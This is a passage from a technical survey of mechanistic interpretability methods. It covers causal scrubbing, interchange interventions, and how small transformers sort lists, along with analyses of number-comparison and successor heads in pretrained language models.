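The tests so far examine one head at a time. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing instead test whether a complete account of the computation predicts the effect of replacing activations.

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the destination, but replaces the activation that supposedly stores a variable with its value from another input, the source. The investigator makes the same replacement in the hypothesised program and checks whether the model and the program give the same output. The compiled sorter, for example, stores each number's rank before the placing head runs. In this example, the destination list is 7, 12, 3, 9 and the source list is 2, 5, 9, 7.

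| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination list | 7 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Its own ranks | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranks from the source list | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Output with its own ranks | 3 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Predicted output with the source's ranks | 7 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

After the replacement, the output is no longer in order, but the program predicts it exactly. A model whose placing head compared the numbers themselves would still write 3, 7, 9, 12. Repeating this on many pairs of lists shows how often the program predicts the model's output.

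Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing each activation with one from a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Components that play no part in the hypothesis can take their activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should leave the behaviour unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the method as a well-known way to confirm a proposed circuit.

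For example, the hypothesis might be that a largest-number head writes only which number is largest. If so, the model should still answer 9 on the list 4, 9, 6 when the head's output is replaced with its output from any other list whose maximum is 9, such as 9, 2, 5. But if the head's attention scores are 0.5 times the token value, patching in its output from 8, 9, 8 makes the model answer 8, because the two 8s together get 55% of the attention weight. The hypothesis is then wrong, because the head's output also depends on how close the other numbers are to the maximum and how often they occur.

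Vague hypotheses pass scrubbing more easily. If the hypothesis is that the head's output depends on the entire list, the output can only be replaced with one from an identical list, so the hypothesis passes but explains nothing. Sampling only lists with large gaps between values would also have hidden the failure on 8, 9, 8.

### How stable the findings are

Two methods can select different components for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two fast approximations to activation patching across five language models and six tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. The two methods' sets for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, whereas one method's sets for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

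Each method found fairly consistent components across examples of a task, but those components were not necessarily specific to that task. With one method, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks. With the other, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. The equivalent check for an ordering claim is to ablate the head on a task that uses the same numbers but doesn't depend on their order.

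The same function can also end up in different heads each time a model is trained. Xu trained the code-word model six times from different random starting points. Every copy learned the task, but each used different heads. A result about one head therefore applies only to that trained model, and a claim about the architecture needs evidence from several training runs.

Rewording the prompt was less disruptive in GPT-2 small. When Munigety patched the strongest name mover, its recovery score was 1.02 on the original prompts and 0.96 on reworded ones, where 1 means full recovery of the normal answer. Smaller features that responded to particular names often still responded after rewording, but their effect on the answer weakened considerably.

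The type of attention may affect how concentrated a function is. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. On the name task, ablating one head was enough to cause 80% damage in all three Qwen2.5 models, while the Pythia models required two to five. Venkatesh notes that the two families also differ in training data and other respects. In two of the Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for the name task was in the first layer, but the random heads ablated as a control came from middle layers, so removing any first-layer head might do similar damage.

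Shared keys and values also complicate patching. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads share four sets of keys and values, so patching one set of value vectors affects seven heads. To test one head, the investigator has to patch only that head's copy of the values, or patch its output after the weighted average.

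## Checking whether another mechanism produces the same sorted output

Interventions can establish what a head does in one trained model, but another model may sort just as accurately by a different method. Perfect sorting is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. An investigator also needs to know which other mechanisms training can produce and which tests distinguish them.

### Two ways for one head to sort

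In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained several one-layer attention-only transformers to sort short lists. Each model had a single head and about 15,000 parameters.

One of them had a causal mask and sorted ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14, writing one number at a time. It sorted all 3,003 possible sets correctly. Like the next-larger heads described earlier, its head filtered out every number no larger than the current one, favoured the smallest of the rest and copied what it attended to.

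That description doesn't fully explain the sorting, because the head attends more to the query number itself than to numbers six or more above it. The next number is exactly six higher in only 9 of the 3,003 sets. The model sorts those sets too, and Qi and Zhong think this is most likely because it saw all of them in training.

Another model had no causal mask and produced the whole sorted list at once. Its lists held one to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed. For most output positions, its head attended almost equally to every number from 0 to 8. The output was sorted even though the attention weights contained no ordering that a rank correlation could detect.

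### How even attention can produce an ordered list

In this model the order comes from the OV circuit. Let the list be $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, and let $x$ be a candidate answer. Each number in the list contributes $\min(0, a_i - x)$ to the candidate's score. The contribution is zero for candidates up to $a_i$ and falls by one for each unit above it. The sum of the contributions is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\; a_i - x).$$

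For place $k$, counting from zero, the model adds a term that favours larger candidates:

$$f_k(x) = f(x) + (k + 0.5)\,x .$$

The candidate with the highest $f_k$ is the number that belongs in place $k$. For the list 3, 10, the scores are:

| Candidate $x$ | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0 | −3 | −7 | −9 |
| First place, $f_0(x)$ | 0 | **1.5** | 0 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Second place, $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | **8** | 7.5 |

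The score peaks at 3 for the first place and at 10 for the second.

The method works for any list because the slope of $f$ at a candidate is minus the number of list entries below it, so the slope of $f_k$ is $k + 0.5$ minus that number. This slope is positive while at most $k$ entries lie below the candidate and negative once $k+1$ do, so the peak falls on the right entry. The method also handles repeated values. On the list 3, 7, 7, 9, the slope drops by two at 7, so 7 is the peak for both the second and third places.

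The trained weights match this formula closely. When the head attends to a number, the effect on the logits rises roughly linearly up to that number and falls linearly after it, with the same slopes for every number. Attending to the start token raises the logits of larger numbers, which supplies the term $(k+0.5)x$. The attention weight on the start token, relative to the weight on a number, grows almost linearly with the output place. An attention plot that left out the start token would therefore hide the main difference between output places.

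The head differs from the formula in two ways. It attends less to 9, which is harmless because $\min(0, 9-x)$ is zero for every candidate from 0 to 9. It also attends more to smaller numbers, but only for the first place, where it finds the minimum through its attention.

The formula also gives some candidates nearly equal scores. Among a million more lists, Qi and Zhong found two that the model sorted incorrectly. For 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, the model wrote only one 8 before switching to 9. The formula scores candidate 8 at 12 and candidate 9 at 11.5 for the second place, so a small irregularity in the learned curves is enough to reverse their order. For 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, the model wrote a 5 in the second place, where the formula's score rises by only 0.5 per unit between 0 and 9.

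Uniform attention doesn't identify a single algorithm either. Weiss and colleagues inferred a bucket sort from fairly uniform attention, in models that could count tokens and then compute the answer at each position. The model that Qi and Zhong trained has no MLP for the second step, so an investigator needs its OV table to see how it computes the answer without one.

An intervention can distinguish filtering from even attention. The investigator gives every number in the list the same attention weight but leaves the start token's share unchanged. A head that filters can then no longer select among the numbers, while a model that attends evenly should still sort them, except perhaps at the first position.

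### A model that may combine the two algorithms

Filtering for larger numbers fails when a list contains repeats, because the next number may equal the current one. Qi and Zhong trained a third model on exactly this case, with a causal mask and ten numbers from 0 to 9. It sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of harder lists, many of which contained only a few different numbers. Two of its errors were:

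| Input | Correct output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 9, 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1 | five 1s, five 9s | five 1s, an 8, four 9s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | six 8s, four 9s | seven 8s, three 9s |

On the list of 1s and 9s, the model stopped writing 1s at the right place but switched to a number that was not in the list. On the list of 8s and 9s, it switched one place too late.

Qi and Zhong suspect that this model mixes the two algorithms. Its attention is fairly even when the query and the attended number are both between 0 and 4. When both are between 5 and 9, attention leans partly towards larger numbers, as it would with filtering. The filtering pattern appeared early in training, and attention then became somewhat more even. They propose that filtering is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat.

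To test whether the previous number mattered, they gave the head the same query regardless of which number the model had just written. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and accuracy reached 100%. Access to the previous number had evidently made the task harder to learn. This result fits their explanation but does not prove that the original model used both algorithms. A direct test would replace the query token separately in the low and high ranges and compare the effects on the answer.

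### One architecture, two outcomes

Qi and Zhong changed the mask and the lists between models, while Gatmiry and colleagues varied only the random starting weights, keeping the task, the architecture and the order of the training data fixed. Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer models had one head per layer and no positional encoding, and learned to sort 16 distinct numbers.

Removing the second attention layer left some of these models intact and reduced the accuracy of others to almost zero, with hardly any in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the models that don't need this layer *single-stage* and the others *two-stage*. Removing the first attention layer broke every model.

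Single-stage and two-stage models both sorted random lists of the training length perfectly, but only the two-stage models stayed almost perfectly accurate on longer lists. A correct explanation of one trained model could therefore be wrong for another.

At average gaps, the second-layer head of a two-stage model gives its largest weight to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first-layer head. Someone who studied only the first layer would find a fairly good next-larger head and might conclude that it does the whole task.

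### Redirecting each layer by gap size

Gatmiry and colleagues tested which layer controls the answer by redirecting attention in 23 two-stage models that sorted lists of 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. In one intervention, they forced the first layer's head to attend to a chosen number, but let the change affect only the path that bypasses the second attention layer. In the other, they forced the second layer's head to attend to the chosen number. They then counted how often the model wrote that number.

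| Gap to the correct next number | First layer redirected | Second layer redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Often works, but varies widely between models | Also works, with variation between models |
| 10 | Works much less often | Works almost every time |
| 20 | Almost never works | Works almost every time |

At a gap of 1, each intervention worked by itself on the same input about 20% of the time, so both layers can influence the answer. At larger gaps, the second layer determines it.

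Forcing attention onto a number shows what the model does with the number a head selects, but not how the head selects it. But two other measurements agree with the division by gap size. As the gap grows, the first layer's head shifts its attention from the unsorted list to the separator and to numbers the model has already written, none of which can be the next answer. Most two-stage models also don't need the second attention layer when the gap is 1, as noted earlier.

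Accuracy also depended on the size of the current number. Without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was near chance for small current numbers, rose steeply at around 150 and was almost perfect above 250. At a gap of 10 it levelled off at about 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero throughout. A test that used only large numbers would have made the first layer look far more capable than it is.

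### Evidence that the first layer narrows the search

Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer also helps the second layer choose the next number by supplying an upper limit, so the second layer has to search only between the current number and that limit.

In a test with a current number of 250, the first layer's head was forced to attend to a larger number. The number that the second layer scored highest was then usually between 250 and the forced number. It rose with the forced number, then levelled off at about 300. The second layer's scores depended on what the first head had read at the query's position and hardly at all on what it had read at the candidate numbers' positions.

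In a trained model, the first head usually spreads its attention over several numbers. The researchers imitated this by splitting its attention equally among two, three or four numbers. The second head then followed the smallest of those numbers more closely than it followed their average. This suits the task, because the right answer is the smallest candidate above the current number.

The limit seems to reach the second attention layer through the first layer's MLP. In 13 two-stage models, restricting the second attention layer to that MLP's output lowered sorting accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. Two others with the largest vocabulary also used other parts of the residual stream, so the mechanism varies even among two-stage models.

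These interventions establish that the first head's choice affects where the second head attends, but not that this narrowing raises its accuracy to 99.5%. The pattern also broke down when the forced number was very close to the current one. A sharper test would supply a false limit. If the current number is 250 and the next is 280, forcing the first head onto 260 should make the second head miss 280.

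The counts of candidate numbers are consistent with the proposal. At the training length, each head in a two-stage model gives a weight above 0.04 to about 1.5 tokens on average, compared with 3.6 for the first head of a single-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the first head's count is 3.1 in two-stage models and 8.7 in single-stage ones. The second head's count grows faster and reaches about 6 on lists 16 times as long.

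### Starting weights decide the outcome

Gatmiry and colleagues could control which kind of model they got by changing the spread of the starting weights. When they drew the weights of both layers at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. All of the models did when they raised the standard deviation to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when they instead raised it to 0.012 in the first layer.

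They suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops structure sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, training puts little pressure on the second to contribute. Consistent with this, the second head of a single-stage model almost never attends to the number the model is about to write. When the second layer's starting scale was too large, some models relied on that layer more heavily and did worse on longer lists.

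The 26% figure is specific to that set-up. Nearly all models were single-stage when the vocabulary had 64 numbers, but most were two-stage when it had 512. With 256 numbers, all models were two-stage when the embeddings had 32 dimensions, and none were when they had 80. Models seem to use the second layer when the task is hard for the first layer, given its capacity.

Extra layers allow more outcomes. Among 50 four-layer models whose layers had equal starting scales, some needed two attention layers to sort, some three and some all four. None could sort with the first layer alone, but 14 of the 50 could when the researchers halved the starting scale of the later layers. The account of small and large gaps did not fit these deeper models well.

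### Why crowded lists break single-stage models

Longer lists from the same vocabulary have smaller gaps, on average, between neighbouring values in the sorted list. If a list has $K$ distinct numbers drawn at random from $N$ consecutive integers, the expected share of these neighbouring pairs that differ by exactly one is $K/N$. With a vocabulary of 256, this is about 6% for lists of 16, 25% for lists of 64 and 100% for a list that contains every number.

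Single close pairs are therefore common in training, but long runs of consecutive integers are not. A random list of 16 numbers from 256 has about a $2 \times 10^{-23}$ chance of consisting entirely of consecutive integers. Training used about 250 million lists, so it almost certainly never included one like this.

A run of consecutive integers is harder than an isolated pair because the head splits its attention among more candidates. For a head whose score falls by 0.5 per unit, the next number gets over 99.9% of the attention if it is 1 higher than the current number and the one after it is 16 higher. In a long run, that share drops to the 39% calculated earlier. The MLPs then have to recover the right answer from a blend that was rare in training.

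The model fails on short consecutive lists even though they are no longer than its training lists, which suggests that crowding causes the failure. Crowding also explains why two-stage models do better, because their first layer handles small gaps accurately and their second handles larger ones.

A single-stage model, which uses only one attention layer, can still stay accurate on longer lists. In one of the set-ups with two heads per layer, every model was single-stage and every one stayed accurate. An investigator therefore has to test accuracy on longer lists directly, because the number of layers in use doesn't reliably predict it.

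### Why the pattern reverses for finding a minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture on a related task, reporting the smallest of 16 numbers drawn from 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again some models needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the two-stage models lost more accuracy than the single-stage models as lists grew.

Two-stage models do poorly when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which is more common in longer lists. Single-stage models do better on such lists but worse on repeated numbers, which require a larger lead in attention score, as the margin condition in an earlier section explains.

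That explanation is incomplete, because repeats also become more common. The second-smallest value occurs more than once in about 0.2% of lists of 16 numbers and about 12% of lists of 1,024. For the pattern to reverse, crowding must harm performance more than repeats do at those lengths. Gatmiry and colleagues leave a closer study to future work.

The division was less clear in a third task, in which the model received a set of coin values and a target amount and repeatedly subtracted the largest coin that fitted. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but many relied on it only partly. A more elaborate mechanism may therefore generalise better or worse, depending on which inputs it handles badly and how often the new data contain them.

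### A two-layer sorter that fails on long lists

An earlier two-layer model also appears to sort in stages. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained transformers on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats allowed. They compared the residual stream at each step with each number's embedding and unembedding vectors to see which numbers it represented.

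On the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the residual stream at the end-of-input marker pointed most strongly towards the minimum, 5, after the first attention layer. When the model had just written 43, the residual stream after the second attention layer pointed towards both 43 and its successor, 78. The final MLP removed most of the 43, which left 78 as the answer. Gatmiry and colleagues note the resemblance to their two-stage models. However, Awasthi and Gupta only read the activations and did not intervene to check that the model uses them this way.

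The staged mechanism was not enough to sort long lists. With ordinary training, the models correctly sorted under 1% of 100-number lists, even with 160 million training examples or 12 layers. One likely reason is that 80% of the training lists had only two to five numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues also found that none of their two-stage models generalised perfectly when trained on short lists, where small gaps are rare.

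Awasthi and Gupta raised accuracy on lists of 100 to 52.4% by also training the model to name the successor of a given number. Accuracy rose to 92.6% once a tenth of the training lists contained many repeats. Replacing the successor task with a counting task made length generalisation worse. The authors take this as a sign that an extra task helps when it matches the mechanism the model already tends to learn.

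Multiplying the attention scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the list length also raised accuracy at length 100, from 0% to 45.2%, without any extra task. So part of the failure came from attention that spread out too much, even in a model whose general method was suited to longer lists.

### Choosing seeds and test lists

These results can help an investigator decide how many models to train. If 26% of random seeds lead to two-stage models, the probability that three seeds all give the same kind of model is $0.74^3 + 0.26^3$, or about 42%. With ten seeds, it is about 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mechanism that arises in only 5% of runs, the investigator has to train about 59 models.

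Repeating the whole analysis for each seed would be slow. The investigator can first remove each attention layer in turn and record accuracy, which was enough to reveal the division in the sorting models, and then examine one or two models of each kind in detail.

Random test lists don't distinguish the mechanisms well, because both kinds of model sort them perfectly. More useful tests are lists with runs of consecutive integers, lists with large jumps, and, where the task allows repeats, lists with only two different numbers. Each kind of list should appear at several places in the numerical range, because a head may filter among large numbers and attend evenly among small ones.

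Longer lists usually also have smaller gaps between values, so short runs of consecutive integers are a useful control. If a model fails on both kinds of list, that suggests the small gaps are the cause. A model that fails only on the long lists probably has another problem, such as attention that becomes too diffuse.

### Turning a trained sorter into a program

Another way to compare models is to extract the algorithm from each. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, reverse what the Tracr compiler does. They first rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. This step works only if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation. The first version of the program can be enormous, with over 16 million lines for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a text.

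They then remove every part whose removal has little effect on the output, and replace learned tables with simple operations where possible. This leaves a three-line program for the letter-counting model. They accept a program if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs, at every output position.

The program for a sorting model with one layer and one head works as follows on the list 10, 15, 4, 9:

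1. It scores the numbers in the list, with the highest scores for those slightly above the current number. After the separator, it favours the smallest number.
2. It adds up the tokens with the resulting weights, so after writing 4 it holds mostly 9, with some 10 and 15.
3. The MLP sharpens this mixture to a single number. If no number is larger than the current one, the weights are spread out, and the MLP produces an end marker instead.
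4. The program outputs the result.

This is the filtering algorithm that Qi and Zhong found, with an MLP to clean up imprecise attention.

Huang and colleagues trained ten models with this architecture, each from a different seed. All ten stayed accurate on longer lists and yielded usable sorting programs. The models had the same set of remaining connections and yielded only two distinct programs between them.

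This is compatible with the division that Gatmiry and colleagues found. One-layer models have no second layer, so they cannot differ in whether they use one. The training lists also had up to 50 numbers from a vocabulary of 150, so in the longest lists a third of neighbouring pairs in sorted order differed by one, compared with 6% for lists of 16 from 256. Both differences make a single-layer solution that fails on lists with many close values less likely.

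A program that meets the 90% threshold can still differ from its model on rare inputs. After simplification, the sorting program matched its model on about 90% of lists. The remaining 10% could include the lists with runs, jumps or other unusual features that distinguish one mechanism from another. An investigator should therefore test the program and the model on a separate set of such lists and check that they make the same mistakes.

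Failure to extract a program from a model is also hard to interpret. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting, copying and counting, Huang and colleagues extracted short programs from the representative models that generalised to longer inputs, but none from those that did not. However, they compared each program with its model on long inputs too, where a model that fails to generalise may behave erratically. When they compared them only on inputs of training length, they could simplify three of six such models. A model that fails to sort long lists may therefore still follow a simple rule on short ones.

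### Whether a mechanism can be identified uniquely

Even a program that matches perfectly may not be the only correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

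XOR has several formulas, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps, so explaining a network that computes XOR requires identifying which steps it uses.

Méloux and colleagues found that multiple conflicting explanations of the same network passed the standard tests. Many parts of the network reproduced its output perfectly, and a given part could be read as logic gates in many consistent ways. Two different algorithms also scored perfectly on interchange interventions, each at several locations in the network. The explanations conflict because they assign different intermediate steps to the same computation or place the same step in different neurons.

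Researchers can't always identify a single mechanism by choosing the simplest explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits remain even after a researcher selects for both accuracy and minimal size. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the network swaps two equally simple explanations, so a researcher cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

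Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that comparing networks at all requires accepting some ambiguity. Saying that the sorters of Qi and Zhong and of Huang and colleagues both "filter and take the smallest" means ignoring that only one of them uses an MLP.

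It is less clear how serious the problem is in large models. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found different circuits that could replace one another, which they interpret as evidence that the problem persists in large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative sufficient groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is a reason to report results for a claimed sorting head separately for lists where the answer is close and lists where it is clear.

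Interventions can distinguish the sorting mechanisms in this section, so these mechanisms don't share the ambiguity of the XOR explanations. Evenly spread attention and filtering respond differently when the query token changes, and single-stage and two-stage models respond differently when a layer is removed. Some remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every score in a row of the QK table doesn't change the attention weights, so there is no need to determine which version the model has.

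Where ambiguity matters, the investigator can state what the conclusion assumes. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three common assumptions behind activation patching: that the chosen components include every relevant causal path, that the patch does not activate a dormant one, and that the metric captures the property in question. For a next-larger head, the first assumption would fail if another layer also selected the number at small gaps, as happens in many two-stage models. Redirecting each layer separately at several gap sizes would expose that failure, which an average over random lists could hide.

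## Testing heads that handle number size in pretrained language models

No study has yet shown that a pretrained language model has a next-larger head or a sorting head. Researchers have found heads that carry a number from one position to another, heads that turn a number into its successor, and heads that pick out list items of a requested kind. In the two most detailed accounts of how a language model compares numbers, MLPs make the comparison and the heads only supply the numbers.

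### The greater-than task in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. The prompt doesn't list possible end years, so the model has to compare 32 with every possible answer.

Hanna and colleagues traced this ability to a small part of the model. According to Haklay and colleagues, who reuse the task, several heads attend to the 32, or whatever number is in its place, and carry it to the last position. The MLPs in the last four layers, 8 to 11, then raise the probability of every year above 32 and lower the probability of the rest.

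Patching can test this account. Suppose a second prompt has the start year 1768. If the heads carry the start year, copying their outputs from the second run into the first should make the model favour years above 68. Copying the MLPs' outputs should have the same effect, so these two patches alone don't locate the comparison. An investigator can locate it by checking which years each component's output favours. A component that only carries the number favours 32 itself, while one that has made the comparison lowers the scores of years up to 32 and raises the scores of later years. In the summary by Haklay and colleagues, the heads' outputs favour the start year itself, and the MLPs raise the scores of the years after it.

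A single attention plot of the 1732 prompt could mislead, because 32 is the largest number in it (the others are both 17). A head that attends to the largest number would therefore attend to 32 too. If the start year were 1705, such a head would attend to a 17 instead, but the heads in this circuit still attend to the 05. Their attention doesn't depend on size, so it can't be what orders the numbers.

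Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, analyzed three of these heads: head 1 in layer 9 (written 9.1), 6.9 and 5.5. They applied singular value decomposition to each head's QK matrix, which splits every attention score into contributions from 64 components. They then trained a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each component, to keep as few components as possible while holding the model's output probabilities close to the original.

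| Head | Component | Prompts in which the start year gets the component's highest score | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 31 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | 3 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | 26 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |
| 6.9 | 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6.9 | 18 | 83.3% | 0.15 |
| 6.9 | 7 | 83.3% | 0.000007 |

Several components of the same head pick out the same token, and head 5.5 also shows this redundancy. Component 26 of head 9.1 favours the start year in nine out of ten prompts, yet the mask removes it almost completely. A component can therefore favour the right number without contributing much to the answer, even in a head that matters.

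Ahmad, Joshi and Modi describe the heads as finding the "endpoint" and call head 6.9's behaviour numerical discrimination. But the prompt doesn't contain the end year, so the token the heads find must belong to the start year, and finding it involves no comparison. All five percentages they report for head 6.9 are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that some may be based on very few prompts.

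The masked model matched the original's answer on only 33% of greater-than prompts, compared with 77% on the name task. The 33% figure is hard to interpret because greater-than prompts have many right answers. A model that switches from 1745 to 1750 no longer matches the original but is still correct. The total probability assigned to all years after the start year would be a better measure.

### Successor heads

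The successor of a token is the next one in a fixed order, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "8" after "7". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that produce successors, using a test based on the OV circuit:

1. Pass a token such as "Monday" through the embedding and the model's first MLP.
2. Multiply the result by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, as if the head gave "Monday" all its attention.
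3. Compare the resulting logits for all the days. The head passes if "Tuesday" has the highest.

The test uses the matrix $W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, which Gould and colleagues call the effective OV circuit. A head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes the test, and a successor head is one that passes on more than half. The tokens are the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months and letters. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

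About two thirds of the listed tokens are numerals, so a head could reach a score of one half on numerals alone. The separate scores for each type of sequence, which Gould and colleagues also report for the best heads, are therefore more informative than the overall score.

The test for successor heads uses no list and no query token. One column of the OV table can store the fact that 8 follows 7, whereas ranking a number depends on which other numbers are present. A successor head and a next-larger head give the same answer when the numbers are consecutive. A model could sort 5, 3, 4 with a successor head once it had found the 3, so any test for a next-larger head needs lists with gaps between the numbers.

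Successor heads contain some information about number size. When the head with the highest successor score in Pythia-1.4B attends to an ordinal such as "fifth", it gives later ordinals higher logits than earlier ones. With this greater-than bias, a head can favour larger numbers after attending to just one number, without comparing two numbers in the text.

Much of what the head encodes about numbers has little to do with size, though. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of features, and found one feature for each final digit. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "172", "second" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 shifted the head's output to "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.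 They often failed when it was smaller. Changing the 5 in "35" to a 3 pushed the output into the forties, because the greater-than bias outweighed the edit.

The same head also does unrelated things. On 128 passages of ordinary text, Gould and colleagues replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average and measured how much worse the predictions became. Predicting successors accounted for 38% of the head's benefit. The rest included predicting acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and 29% fitted none of their categories. The name "successor head" therefore describes only the head's most common function, and an ablation on mixed text would measure several functions at once.

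### Naming the larger of two numbers

In the second detailed account of number comparison, Hindupur and colleagues found that head 14 in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only copies the first number to the second number's position, where MLP neurons compare the two.

In one of their patching experiments, the model has to give the maximum of 60 and 10 in the source prompt and the maximum of 3 and 10 in the destination prompt. When activations from the source run are patched into the destination run, the model answers 3. The patch transfers the information that the first number is larger, rather than the number 60 itself, and the model then outputs whichever number comes first in the destination prompt. An investigator who tracked only the logit of 60, a standard metric, would have concluded that the patch had failed.

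The comparison itself happens in a plane. After the head has added its output, the activation at the second number's position contains

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions that encode their size, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions. Each pair of numbers becomes a point in the plane that these directions span, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the others.

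The model computes the answer from that line in more than one step. Neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond only to certain ranges of numbers, and neurons in layer 15 combine their outputs into a nearly perfect overall comparison. When Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane while holding twelve of these neurons at their original activations, the patch had a much weaker effect, which is good evidence that the comparison runs through those neurons. The head also passed a causal test, since patching its output had the largest effect of any head in its layer, but it delivers one of the two numbers rather than comparing them.

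Given three numbers, the model computes at the second number's position whether that number is larger than the first, and at the third number's position whether that number is the largest of the three. It stores each result at the position where it computed it, and an attention head later collects the results at the end of the prompt. If such a head attended most to the largest number, its attention plot would look like that of a head that compares the numbers to find the largest, even though the model had already compared them.

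### Heads that write a yes-or-no answer

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, report a more direct role for heads. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and paired each question with a version that swapped the two numbers. They patched each head's output at the last position from the "yes" prompt into the "no" prompt. The table shows the share of the logit difference that the strongest heads restored.

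| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads create the greater-than signal in the Qwen models, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The figures support this for Gemma but not clearly for Llama, where the strongest head stands out more from the second strongest than it does in Qwen2.5-7B.

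Their better evidence is the layer at which "yes" and "no" prompts separate when the residual stream is projected onto its first two principal components. In the Qwen models, the prompts separated only after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama they had already separated by layer 13, two layers before its strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, well before layer 25. But the first two components show only the largest differences between activations, so a weaker signal could have existed earlier in the Qwen models as well. A probe trained on the whole activation would be a stricter test. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both of the important heads in layer 24, so at least some of the relevant information comes from earlier layers.

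The researchers also added varying amounts of each head's main output direction to that head's activation. The model's preference between "yes" and "no" shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, and the answer often flipped. The direction clearly affects the answer, but it could stand for "the first number is larger" or simply for "yes", because the larger number comes first in every "yes" prompt.

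Changing ">" to "<" would distinguish a head that writes the order of the numbers from one that writes the answer, because the first should produce the same output for both questions and the second should reverse it. All of these tests concern what the heads write, so they don't show whether any of the heads attends to numbers according to their size.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, makes the bolder claim that even-numbered heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do not. The model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 in a chat format but answers correctly in a simpler one. Sandoval corrected this error by intervening on attention in layer 10, and drew the conclusion about even and odd heads from that work.

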